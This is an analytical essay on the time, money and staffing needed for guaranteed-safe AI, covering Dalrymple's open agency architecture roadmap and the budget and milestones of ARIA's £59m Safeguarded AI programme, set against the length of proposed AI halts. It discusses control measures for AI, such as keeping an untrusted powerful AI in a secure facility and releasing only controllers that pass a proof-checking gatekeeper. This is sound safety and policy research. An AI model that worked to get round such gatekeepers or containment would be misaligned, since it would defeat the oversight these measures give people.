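# Time and resource estimates for guaranteed-safe AI, compared with the length of a negotiated halt

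## What guaranteed-safe AI is, and what an estimate of its cost has to cover

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of AI safety research programmes. They share the aim that nobody should deploy an advanced AI system without a checkable mathematical argument that it will stay within stated limits, and an upper bound on the probability that it will not. In May 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark gave the name to approaches that combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces or checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The family includes Dalrymple's earlier "open agency architecture" and Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's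 Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research.

The time and cost of building such systems also matter outside the field. Some campaigners want governments to halt the development of more capable AI until developers can guarantee its safety, and such a halt would last at least as long as the research takes. The published estimates are hard to compare, partly because they cover different things.

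### The three components on a power grid

Proponents often use the electricity grid as an example. Grid operators keep "spinning reserves", power plants that run at part load to cover a sudden shortfall, and Britain's operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that AI could run the grid with less waste, but that "probably safe" is not good enough. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, the lack of safety guarantees prevents industry from adopting controllers that learn by trial and error.

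Suppose an operator will accept an AI controller only if its chance of causing a blackout is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a level Dalrymple takes from nuclear power. Testing on the live grid could not establish this, because 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years of operation without a blackout, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Simulation is faster, but its results can be no more accurate than the simulator's model of the grid.

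The safety specification states the operator's wish as a formula: for every starting condition in an agreed set, the probability of a blackout within a year must be at most 1 in 10,000. Somebody has to decide what counts as a blackout and what counts as causing one. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, handles causation by having the specification limit the chance of harm that would not have happened had the AI done nothing. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway therefore does not count against the controller.

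The world model describes the system that the formula refers to. It has to include the physics of voltage and frequency, the weather, electricity demand, equipment failures, and the controller itself, since its decisions affect the rest of the system. Some events can be given probabilities. For others, such as a cyberattack, that may not be possible, so the model lists what could happen and the proof has to hold in the worst case. The 2024 thesis requires teams of people to audit the model, because the verifier's proof assumes that the model is correct.

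The verifier connects the two, and a proof certificate makes it trustworthy. A certificate is extra data, delivered with an answer, that lets a small, simple program confirm the answer without relying on whoever found it.

A simplified power grid illustrates the idea. Its state is a single number *k*, the count of spare generating units, and the lights go out when *k* reaches zero. With the controller in charge, *k* falls by one each hour with probability 0.1 and rises by one with probability 0.9. These rules are the whole world model. The specification requires that, starting from five spare units, the chance of *ever* reaching zero stay below 1 in 10,000.

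The certificate for this grid is one formula, V(*k*) = 1/9^*k*, and the verifier has three things to check:

- V is never negative, and it equals 1 at a blackout, where *k* = 0.
- V does not rise on average. One hour later its expected value is 0.1 × 1/9^(*k*−1) + 0.9 × 1/9^(*k*+1), which works out to exactly 1/9^*k*, its present value.
- V starts low enough. With five spare units it is 1/59,049.

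By Ville's inequality, a theorem of probability, a non-negative quantity that does not rise on average reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its starting value. So the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 59,049, and the controller passes. With four spare units, the figure would be 1 in 6,561 and the controller would fail. Checking V took only arithmetic, though finding it took some insight.

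The 2024 thesis proposes using certificates of this general type, among others, and would let untrusted AI systems search for proofs because proofs are easier to check than to find. That gap is far wider for a real grid. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that Nora Ammann wrote in May 2026 after succeeding Dalrymple as programme director, warns that a closed-form proof of stability may be unattainable for a grid controlled by a neural network. It proposes training a second neural network to serve as V and keeping the checker small.

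A certificate can't correct a wrong model. If a spare unit really drops out with probability 0.2 and not 0.1, the true chance of a blackout from five units is 1 in 1,024, almost ten times the limit, yet the proof still passes its check because it is valid for the grid it describes. Dalrymple proposes continuous monitoring after deployment to detect when the real grid departs from the model, and the 2024 thesis adds a backup controller with lower performance and stronger guarantees. Both help, but neither supplies the correct probability. In the toy grid we assumed 0.1, but for a real grid somebody has to establish that number, along with many others and the rules that connect them.

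Guarantees also vary in strictness. The strictest grade in the 2024 thesis is a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, with a proof certificate. The thesis also accepts statistical estimates with a proven limit on their error, and estimates that become correct only as computation grows without limit, provided that an adversarial search for worst cases accompanies them. The looser grades may well take less time and money, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which grade it covers.

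### Why advocates of a halt name these systems

A halt needs a condition for ending it, and a mathematical guarantee of safety is attractive because an outsider could check it. The campaign group PauseAI wants a ban on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless their safety can be guaranteed; PauseAI (2024) adds that if the problem proves unsolvable, the training should never go ahead. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes that development resume when building provably safe AI becomes possible. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency that would set a legal limit on computation and could raise it once safety reaches, for example, "the level of provable safety guarantees". ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* would prevent superintelligence from being built for 20 years and lists safe-by-design engineering among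 the things to develop once the international system is stable.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that provable safety is the *only* path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They also expect it to become technically feasible soon, with AI doing much of the verification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that AGI without at least a quantitative safety bound should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. Someone who agrees that provable safety is the only path might settle for a short halt if they also expect it to be feasible soon, but has a reason to want a long one if they doubt that.

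PauseAI's condition is incomplete, though, because "becomes possible" has no defined endpoint. A grid controller with a valid certificate would be a provably safe AI system, but nobody thinks its arrival should restart the training of the largest general models.

### Three endpoints

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis contains three endpoints, and they are very far apart.

The nearest goal, according to the programme's thesis, is a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. An AI tool or controller would have to beat existing operations there on both performance and robustness, and full deployment would have to be worth billions of pounds. Balancing an electricity grid is one candidate.

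The step beyond that is a general workflow, which the thesis calls a "viable, universal solution" for many valuable applications. A team working in a new domain would still have to write a world model and a specification, but it could verify a controller against them without new research.

The most distant endpoint is the end of the acute risk period, the time during which a badly built or misused advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and nothing is yet in place to prevent it. In the thesis, systems with quantitative guarantees would eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough that superhuman AI agents could safely be released from their restrictions.

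The time figures in the thesis refer to different endpoints and are different kinds of number. The date for the demonstration is a deadline, set by the programme's closing date. The figure for the end of the acute risk period, "<15 years", is a ceiling, because Dalrymple argues that rivals might agree to restraint if the wait were that short. Dalrymple also assumes 10 years for this endpoint in a model of those rivals' choices. A further figure, 3 to 10 years for ARIA's kind of research to open up "novel safety and governance avenues", belongs to none of the three endpoints. The thesis therefore contains several figures that could be accurately quoted as the time guaranteed-safe AI will take.

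A first demonstration, a general workflow and the end of the acute risk period each need a separate time estimate. The thesis selects its demonstration domains for being tractable. Scientists must already understand the phenomenon, it must be predictable in principle, and there must be an existing controller to compare against. A power grid meets all three criteria, but defence against a hostile superhuman AI probably fails the first, since there is no settled science of what such an adversary would try. A certified grid controller in three years would therefore be little evidence of when a general workflow will be ready, and even less of when the acute risk period will end. Nor can the date of a first demonstration be inferred from a ten-year path to safety, since it could come in year two or year eight. Even a finished workflow would protect nobody if operators ignored it. The thesis treats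 adoption as a separate problem, with its own strand of funding to meet the objection that "no one would really use them".

### What an estimate has to count

Five quantities are at issue, and a complete estimate would give all of them for a named endpoint:

- *Calendar time*, the only one that compares directly with the length of a halt.
- *Money*, which is what funders publish most readily.
- *Staff*, in person-years, one person-year being the work of one full-time person for one year. Scarcity matters as much as the total: the 2024 thesis leaves it an open question whether strong enough machine-learning researchers would come to the UK for the work.
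- *Compute*, the processor time for training AI systems and searching for proofs.
- *Modelling effort*, the work of writing a world model and a specification and getting experts to check them. One team in the programme, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain in the course of building its models, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

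These can only partly replace one another. Better AI can replace staff time with compute in the search for a proof, as it could have found V for the toy grid. It is less clear that compute can replace an engineer who knows how a particular substation fails. Extra staff also do not shorten every task. In the 2024 plan, the software builders had to get their requirements from the theorists before they could win the larger award to build anything, and a bigger budget would not entirely remove that step.

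A programme's planned duration can also be mistaken for a forecast of when it will reach its goal. Ammann, who directs Safeguarded AI, gives its dates as mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA decided to fund the work for that period, and could have chosen the same period whether the general workflow was five years away or fifty. Ammann expects other people to build the most consequential applications after the programme ends, so reading 2027 as the date when guaranteed-safe AI arrives would contradict that expectation.

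There are few true forecasts in this field, so estimates have to draw on five other kinds of evidence. Proponents' plans show what the people closest to the work thought it needed, though they were also seeking support for it at the time. Delivery records show how much of a plan survived once a programme had money and staff. Measurements from comparable work, mainly formal software verification, show how much effort finished proofs took, though mostly for systems far easier to model than a grid. ARIA's strategic model shows how long rivals would have reason to hold back if its assumptions about their incentives are right. Proposals for halts show how much time advocates want, and past moratoria and arms agreements show how long states have kept such promises.

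## The roadmap of the open agency architecture

The open agency architecture is Dalrymple's plan for reaching the most distant of the three endpoints, the end of the acute risk period. He first posted it in December 2022, under the name davidad, as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he called an early draft and which had no dates, staffing or budget. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie explained the plan at greater length in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023) after conversations with Dalrymple, who proofread their text and wrote much of its annex, which contains the dates.

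Dalrymple has since dropped the name and considers the draft largely outdated by his thesis for Safeguarded AI. But the ARIA programme aims first at demonstrations in narrow domains, so the older texts are still the ones to consult on what it might take to model, in Kolly and Segerie's words, "a large portion of all human knowledge".

### From world model to deployed policy

The work starts with the world model. Language models close to human ability would use the scientific literature to write formal descriptions of how things behave, and people would check these line by line. A version-control system, like the ones programmers use to track edits, would record who had approved which piece and where experts disagreed. The world model has to work at several scales. It needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion if a robot is running a chemistry experiment, but it can usually ignore molecules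 if the robot is only moving boxes.

Much of science is uncertain, so Dalrymple wants a large set of models and a guarantee that holds for all of them. He proposes using infra-Bayesianism, an extension of probability theory that allows a range of probabilities where nobody can justify a single number. In the toy grid, suppose the engineers can't justify the figure of 0.1 for the probability that a spare unit drops out, and can say only that it is at most 0.15. With five spare units, the best bound is about 1 in 5,800, which misses the target of 1 in 10,000. A sixth unit brings it to about 1 in 33,000. The grid therefore needs one more generating unit because of the uncertainty, and a world model full of wide ranges would permit only very cautious policies.

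Stakeholders would provide the safety specification, and language models would help them express their wishes in the world model's formal language. A typical entry might be that the AI must not increase anyone's probability of dying. Other language models would look for situations that satisfy every entry but that people would still hate. Some entries would describe the AI's task. Because the stakeholders' demands will conflict, a bargaining algorithm would choose among the candidate policies.

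An AI system then learns a policy by trial and error inside the world model. The verifier here is a model checker, a program that tries to prove bounds on the policy's behaviour across everything the world model allows. Untrusted AI systems can suggest shortcuts to the checker, but these affect only how long the checker takes. If the policy passes, the stakeholders review it and vote on whether to deploy it.

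In deployment, a top-level policy makes abstract decisions and trains narrow agents for single tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm. The policy and the agents each have a time limit, and their reward turns negative if they fail to shut down gracefully by then. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents. In Dalrymple's draft, however, the founding coalition sets the top-level limit at "some number of decades". That longer limit implies much more work, because the world model has to stay accurate while the policy changes the world, at first by building what Dalrymple calls planetary-scale infrastructure. With a limit of a week, people can delete a disappointing policy and start again.

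He wants the decades so that researchers can solve a more ambitious form of alignment. The system is a stop-gap, and the research would still be unfinished when it arrived.

### Four hypotheses and the effort behind them

Dalrymple names four hypotheses on which the plan depends. Most of the modelling effort falls under the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that people can build a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that some group of humans can understand all of it the way they understand existing science. Dalrymple expects this to mostly involve consolidating what scientists already know, though he concedes that unaided humans would find it hard to write down formally.

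Kolly and Segerie found several gaps. Much scientific knowledge is not in a form that a computer can use. They knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and could not say how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include. They also report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, said only three people in the world fully understood her series of articles on it. That is a serious staffing problem for a project that needs experts from every science to review the work. Dalrymple is optimistic about review on this scale because, he writes, at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. But Google can hire from the very large number of people who already read its programming languages. The world model would probably need a new language, and a commenter under Kolly and Segerie's post thought that even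 a successful one would take about five years to become free of bugs and gain supporting tools.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that a set of features that humans can understand is enough for safety. If it is true, it would save the effort of formalising the whole of ethics. Kolly and Segerie repeat Dalrymple's analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple hopes to define most of the features as violations of boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and the outside world. Such a specification would cover violence and pandemics, but probably not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding features that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution, but Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on them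 for decades. Even if the hypothesis is true, negotiation would take time, because somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are and how much weight each one gets.

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis concerns compute, and it requires the proofs to become possible soon enough for a large enough coalition to gain by switching to the method. Kolly and Segerie pointed to fast progress in the best verification tools, which could handle networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. For AI systems that act in an environment, though, model checking worked only in simple settings, and Kolly and Segerie were unsure whether it could scale up within a few years. One commenter expected that even a preliminary stage of training could need orders of magnitude more compute than the leading language models of 2024–2026. The same commenter worried that each new scientific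 finding would invalidate the world model, in which case some of the computation would have to be repeated.

Dalrymple was most confident in the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, which holds that an AI system can perform well under a time limit without making its effects permanent. It looks like the cheapest of the four to test, since small experiments in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could begin at once.

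If any of the four is false, Dalrymple expects people to notice before deployment, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is an advantage in a safety plan, but it would be less reassuring to governments that had agreed to a halt so that the attempt could succeed, since they would have used up the time and still have no safe way to end the halt.

### The dates

The annex to Kolly and Segerie's post sets out four stages:

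| Stage | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | Proofs of concept, including the mathematical framework for the world model, a toy version of the game *Super Mario*, and language models that speed up model checking |
| 2. First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Projects inside AI laboratories |
| 3. Laboratory commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal arrangement under which laboratories jointly increase their investment in the architecture |
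| 4. International consortium | By 2029, with planning from 2024 | An international body to build the architecture |

The roadmap's last date, 2029, is when the consortium starts building the architecture. The six years from 2023 to 2029 are therefore preparation. The roadmap includes no estimate for the period that matters most for the length of a halt, from the start of construction to a verified and deployed policy.

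The dates are also weaker than forecasts. The annex presents them as the roadmap for a case in which everything happens as fast as possible. It justifies 2029 on political grounds rather than by calculating the work involved, on the reasoning that the consortium must be credible by then or people who want faster AI progress will experience it as a slowdown.

Turan, Collins and colleagues (2023) published a second roadmap in May of that year, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, with Dalrymple and Segerie among the contributors. It proposed starting small, with tools for decisions such as participatory budgeting. The work is divided into nine projects, five of which concern world modelling. In the simplest version, the "world model" is a council of experts who write down what they think each policy would lead to. The document has no timetable, headcount or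 budget. Its only indication of how long any of the work takes is that Dalrymple and three colleagues had spent "a few days" on early experiments in simplifying continuous models for a checker, with promising results in low dimensions.

Dalrymple's replies under his original post contain no further dates or staffing figures. When one reader called the plan far too ambitious, Dalrymple agreed that the work should begin with worlds much simpler than ours.

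### Money, staff and a year without larger models

The best-known cost claim about the architecture is that its world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple believed this while accepting that the model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* gives the construction cost as 4.3 billion Swiss francs (CHF) for materials. An older CERN page includes the laboratory's own personnel and puts the cost at CHF 6.5 billion. Other funders paid for most of the detectors, which cost about CHF 1.5 billion altogether. CERN's *Cost comparisons* equates a rounded CHF 4.6 billion with $4 billion, and at that rate CHF 6.5 billion is about $5.7 billion.

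That makes Dalrymple's claim an upper limit of several billion dollars, which is too imprecise to budget from. It applies to the world model, so training and verifying the policy may add to the cost. It also covers only money, not time. The CERN Council approved the collider in December 1994, and the first beam circulated in September 2008, almost 14 years later. A consortium that began in 2029 and took as long would finish around 2043. Software need not take as long to build as a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets, but a project that costs less than the collider could still outlast most proposed halts.

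Kolly and Segerie also say that the project would review roughly two million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. They thought this would be only a bit harder than programming a detailed video game, given AI models that could program one quickly. If a specialist spent an hour on each paper, the reading would take nearly 1,200 person-years, which is large for a research programme but modest for a project on CERN's scale. It would take more work to turn the papers' findings into formal models that fit together and to get experts to agree that the models are right, and neither Dalrymple nor Kolly and Segerie estimate how much.

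No one published a staffing requirement either, but outside surveys estimated existing staff. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) listed about five full-time staff for the architecture, with a question mark, and "very roughly" £50 million in resources. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated 10 to 50 full-time staff for guaranteed-safe AI as a whole. These figures give little indication of what the work would require, though they show that in 2023 the project was far smaller than a collider project.

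In their own criticisms of the plan, Kolly and Segerie argue that training an AI system by this method would be slow and expensive, so the major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and possibly longer if the simulation requires a lot of computation. The year is a minimum, and it probably excludes the research and most of the modelling that have to come first, since the passage is about the cost of training. It would therefore be a mistake to quote this as "guaranteed-safe AI needs a one-year halt".

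Such a halt would also be hard to time. The plan needs language models that can write most of the world model, and in 2023 Kolly and Segerie considered this impossible with the models then available. They also thought that models capable of it would already be able to write papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which they took as the threshold at which AI could start to improve itself. An early halt would therefore stop development before the models were good enough, while a late one would begin when the danger was already acute. Turan and colleagues raise a related worry about the delay that formalisation and verification would cause. They thought it would probably be good if every major laboratory accepted the delay, but that without such commitments some laboratories might choose a riskier and faster path.

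### Objections, and the record after two years

The bluntest objection to the dates came from a commenter under Kolly and Segerie's post, who expected, from intuition rather than calculation, that the simulation would take "closer to 60 years than 6". The "6" seems to come from reading 2029 as the completion date, so the commenter disagrees with the roadmap less than it appears, since six years of preparation followed by several decades of building would fit both views. Two others shared the intuition, and one of them thought that Dalrymple wanted "infeasible rigor" and that a less precise model, tested across many simulated worlds, might give 80% confidence.

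In reply, another commenter described the world model as a very coarse projection of the world, which would take much less work than a full simulation. I think this is the best available answer to the 60-year objection, but coarseness has a drawback, as in the example of the sixth generating unit.

A separate exchange concerned computer security. One reader asked whether the world model would have to include every undiscovered software flaw that an AI might exploit, and whether all the hardware and software would need formal verification. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the reader argued, that alone would refute the comparison with the collider. The respondent answered that the model need not list the flaws, because training can penalise any action for which the model can't rule out an exploit, but conceded that this leaves open how much useful work the AI could still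 do. A coarse model therefore saves years of modelling, but it may do so by forbidding the tasks people wanted the AI to perform.

Kolly and Segerie wrote that "we only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels". A reader with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected that simulating a cube one nanometre across can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days. The reader did not think this ruled out the plan, since people could keep the AI away from scientific experiments and carry out its proposals themselves under tight security.

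A reviewer rejected the collider comparison in a later review of the post on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer, who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person, found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. The reviewer thought useful AI should at least be able to build and run a robot factory, and doubted that anyone could prove such a factory safe by this method. The reviewer gave no rival cost figure either. The comparison and its rejection are both judgements by well-informed people, and neither should carry much weight in a budget.

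The reviewer wanted small prototypes aimed at the main uncertainties. They expected the prototypes to fail and thought it better to find that out early.

Segerie also reviewed the post, about two years after Dalrymple's original proposal, and checked progress against the roadmap. The non-technical parts of the plan were on track, but the technical parts were behind. Dalrymple had won $74 million from ARIA for the successor programme and published a position paper with prominent co-authors including Bengio, and Segerie judged that stage 3 was "almost here". That seems generous, because stage 3 was a joint commitment of more money by AI laboratories, and a government grant and a position paper are at most steps towards one.

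The first stage had gone worse. A large team of mathematicians at ARIA was still working on the framework for the world model, which the roadmap had scheduled for a single quarter of 2023. Nobody had done the work on model-checking heuristics or the toy *Super Mario*. Only the training of language models to write formal models was roughly in place, mostly thanks to general progress in AI. A best-case schedule is bound to slip, but this stage needed the least money and no agreement from outside the project.

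Segerie called the lack of prototypes the "number one concern" preventing a recommendation of safe-by-design research to policymakers. Segerie reasoned that if an infra-Bayesian *Super Mario* was simple to build, somebody should have built it by then, and if it was hard, people should know that. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year could not work out what such a game would be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't either. Segerie still considered this the only plan that could produce a very powerful AI able to end the acute risk period, but added that "it's probably not going to happen in time".

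According to an update in the same discussion, ARIA had called for proposals to build small, self-contained prototypes of the workflow in environments such as Atari games. The roadmap had scheduled a similar demonstration for the third quarter of 2023.

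## What ARIA budgeted and scheduled for Safeguarded AI

The open agency architecture had dates but no budget. Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched at ARIA in 2024, had a budget of £59m, a closing date at the end of 2027 and a list of deliverables. Dalrymple set out the plan in the programme's thesis and in six funding calls between April 2024 and June 2025. The plan stood until November 2025. ARIA has since cancelled the plan's largest item, an £18m award for a machine-learning organisation.

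### The gatekeeper workflow

The programme had three strands. In the tooling strand, mathematicians and software developers would create a language for world models and specifications, and software to store them and check proofs. In the machine-learning strand, one organisation would adapt existing AI models to help write the world models, train controllers and search for proofs. In the applications strand, teams would use the results in industries such as energy and telecommunications.

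Dalrymple called the intended product a "gatekeeper". It would allow an AI system to be deployed in the real world only after a simple program had checked a proof certificate for it. He thought the usual safety tests were too weak for this job because testers can try only a finite set of prompts on a model. Such tests can reveal problems, but finding none gives little reassurance, since users will write prompts that no tester tried. A certificate would cover every starting condition in a stated set, even an infinite one.

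For a power grid, engineers might write the world model and the safety specification with AI assistants that pull figures out of spreadsheets and technical drawings, extract equations from papers and suggest corrections where the data conflict. The engineers would review the suggestions, much as programmers review each other's code. A second, more powerful AI system would then train the controller and look for a proof that the controller meets the specification. Dalrymple assumed that this second system would be unsafe to deploy directly, so it would stay in a secure facility, and only the controller and its certificate would leave.

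The verifier, which is conventional software without machine learning, checks the certificate. If the check fails, the verifier can return a counterexample, such as a sequence of plant failures that ends in a blackout, and the controller trains on that case too. Once the controller is running the grid, a fast version of the verifier can check its decisions in real time and switch to the backup controller when a check fails. Dalrymple suggested these real-time checks for systems where proving every case in advance would take exponentially more computation.

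He split the machine-learning work into four objectives: building world models, drawing correct conclusions from them, verifying plans and training controllers. Applicants were not to work on these separately or one after another, so four separate teams might not have finished four times faster.

The guarantees were easier to obtain because they covered only a limited period ahead (a finite horizon) and mainly concerned harm that the AI system itself might cause. For example, a certificate for a power grid might cover blackouts that the controller could cause within the next hour, but not sabotage at a substation. Dalrymple did keep the older ambition. His first call, for theorists, describes an eventual composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. That model would define safety for a global network of AI systems, but none of the six calls offered money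 to build it.

The workflow also has no guaranteed finishing time. Dalrymple told applicants that the AI might fail to find a proof even where one exists. He accepted this in exchange for a more expressive language, and hoped that rapid progress in AI would make the method useful anyway.

### What would count as success

The headline goal was a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, but Dalrymple's documents differ on how close it had to be to real use. He wanted the machine-learning strand to produce a certified controller that beat uncertified ones, "albeit in simulation", and the applications strand to lead an organisation to keep a system in production. In the August 2024 call for applications, he described operational use by 2028 as a "stretch goal", and by 2025 the final milestone was a deployable product or a real pilot. A certified controller that had run only a simulated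 grid might have met the headline goal but would have missed the final milestone.

The thesis does offer a way to measure partial success. An ideal application would include problems of five sizes, from an almost trivial one, through one that current methods handle routinely, to one that would be "a game-changer" if solved. For electricity, the sizes might run from a single substation to a national network. Observers could then see the largest problem the method had solved, which is more useful for forecasting than a pass or fail.

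Dalrymple left out verified software, which would have been an easier domain. The August 2024 call describes it as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, because the world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification. But ARIA exists to fund things that people doubt, and AI researchers already believed in verified software. The programme therefore concentrated on physical systems, and its budget covers the work of building world models for them, which software verification largely avoids.

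### The £59m by strand

The six calls give these sums:

| Strand | Work | Budget | Teams expected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Theory, first phase | Up to £3.5m | 10–16 | To September 2025 |
| Tooling | Theory, second phase | £1.9m (estimate) | Not given | September 2025 to September 2026 |
| Tooling | Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 | 27–30 months from June 2025 |
| Tooling | Sociotechnical work, first phase | £3.4m | 2–6 | Up to 18 months from March 2025 |
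| Tooling | Sociotechnical work, second phase | £1m | Not given | Call expected in late 2026 |
| Machine learning | Writing full proposals | £1m | Up to 5 | 3.5 months in 2025 |
| Machine learning | Research organisation | £18m | 1 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Applications | First phase | £5.4m | About 10 | To March 2026 |
| Applications | Second phase | £8.4m | 2–4 | To the end of 2027 |

The calls account for £56.8m, but not for the other £2.2m. One entry is slightly uncertain because Dalrymple put the second applications phase at £8.4m in the summary of the August 2024 call and at £8.2m later in it. Innovate UK Business Connect, a network run by the UK's innovation agency, repeats the higher figure in *ARIA*, its notice of the call.

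Tooling takes about 41% of the £59m, machine learning 32% and applications 23%. Theory takes only 9%, but Dalrymple launched the theory call first because most of the plan depended on whether this work made progress. The theorists' joint product was a single definition of the programme's languages, about as long as a dissertation, with one of them as lead author. Ideally, the modelling language would express about twenty kinds of mathematical model, including differential equations, Markov processes (systems that change at random from one state to the next) and games between several players. Users would also be able to join models of different kinds, so that a model of an epidemic could change the demand in a model of the grid.

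Nobody knew how to do this when ARIA awarded the money. Dalrymple did not require a complete plan, and asked applicants only for problems whose solution was plausibly critical to one. He expected some applicants to change direction, perhaps every quarter or even every month. The £5.4m for the two phases of theory therefore paid for about two years of attempts by specialists, and is not an estimate of what a finished language would cost.

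Infrastructure and interfaces cost more because they require professional software. Dalrymple wanted a secure version-control system for world models, a checker that accepts several proof formats, and an interface that lets engineers with no training in the mathematics inspect and correct a model. The teams would spend their first year mainly learning what the other strands needed. ARIA would then decide whether to continue, and would close any project with no viable way forward.

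The sociotechnical funding was for research on who decides what is safe. In the October 2024 call, Dalrymple asked for ways to settle irreconcilable differences between stakeholders and to draw up societal risk curves, which relate how often an accident may happen to how many people it would kill. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use these curves. The limit of 1 in 10,000 in the grid example would have to come from a process of this kind. Dalrymple later funded six teams, the most the call allowed, including a University of Warwick project on combining people's conflicting safety preferences.

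The applications budget is the closest the plan comes to estimating the cost of adding a domain. In the first phase, each team would receive about £540,000 to learn what an industry needed, find data and write models and specifications by hand, beginning with simplified problems. In the second, two to four teams would share £8.4m, or £2.1m to £4.2m each, to build a product with the programme's tools. Together, the two phases come to roughly £2.6m to £4.7m per domain, excluding the cost of the tools. This estimate is relevant to a general workflow, for which the cost of each new domain would matter more than the cost of the first. But Dalrymple set the budget before anyone had taken a domain through the process, so it shows what ARIA was willing to spend and is weak evidence of what the work would have cost.

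The £18m for machine learning is even further from the full cost. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* described it as a grant to "kickstart" the research. In June 2025 Dalrymple required applicants to show conditional commitments of at least £3.6m from other funders and to explain how they would pay for the work after the programme ended. The commitments bring the minimum to £21.6m, and the planned cost of Safeguarded AI to at least £62.6m, of which £59m was ARIA's.

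The recipient also had to be a UK-based non-profit with very strong security, because tools that reliably train AI systems to meet a specification would also work for harmful specifications. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit but could not host the research themselves. Applicants had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. Creating an institution would have used some of the first £18m and some of the first year.

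### The milestones

Dalrymple gave applicants the same dates in the April and June 2025 calls for the machine-learning strand:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | The machine-learning organisation begins work |
| May 2026 | It signs off the initial requirements for the infrastructure and interfaces |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas |
| September 2026 | The theorists hand over the full specification of the languages |
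| August or September 2027 | The developers finish the infrastructure and interfaces |
| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or pilots |

The developers would have had about a year to turn the specification into finished software, and the applications teams would then have had three or four months to turn that software into products. Dalrymple had promised the applications teams early prototypes of the language to work with in the meantime, but its designers did not expect to finish defining it until about 15 months before the programme closed.

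The developers were also to settle their initial requirements in May 2026, four months before the theorists were due to finish the specification. This order is normal in modern software development, and Dalrymple had warned that some requirements would emerge only as the project went on. But a late change to the mathematics could have forced the developers to redo some of their work.

The schedule had little slack. Funding for the theorists ended in September 2026, the month their specification was due. The infrastructure teams had 27 months, from June 2025 to September 2027, the last month allowed for their software. Only the interface teams had a margin, since their 30 months ran until about December 2027. The choice of applications had apparently been delayed already, because in August 2024 Dalrymple had expected to decide on the second phase in early 2026.

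The machine-learning organisation was the riskiest part of the schedule. It would start a year and a half after the programme did, leaving two years for research. It had to approve the requirements within about five months of opening, while still recruiting and securing premises, and in 2027 it would take over maintenance of all the code. In April 2025 Dalrymple also warned that ARIA might fund nobody if no applicant was convincing enough. In that case there would have been no organisation to sign off the requirements in May 2026 or take over the code in 2027, and the applications teams would have had no AI tools from the programme to build with.

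The plan allowed three and a half years from the first theory grants to a first product in a narrow domain, assuming everything went right. The August 2024 call gives the programme's length as four years, which may include the preparation before the grants.

### Staff

Dalrymple's calls give many team counts but almost no headcounts. For the smallest grants in the machine-learning strand, he specified up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, who would spend 3.5 months writing proposals. He otherwise left staffing to the applicants. Infrastructure teams had to submit a staffing plan for each quarter, and several were expected to start hiring only after they had won funding. Applicants for the £18m had to name the outstanding people they wanted to recruit, ideally with letters from them promising to join.

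ARIA did not convert its budget into staff time either. As a rough conversion, £59m would pay for 295 person-years at £200,000 each, including overheads, or 590 at £100,000. These costs per person-year are assumptions and did not come from ARIA. Spread over three and a half years, the total is about 85 to 170 full-time people.

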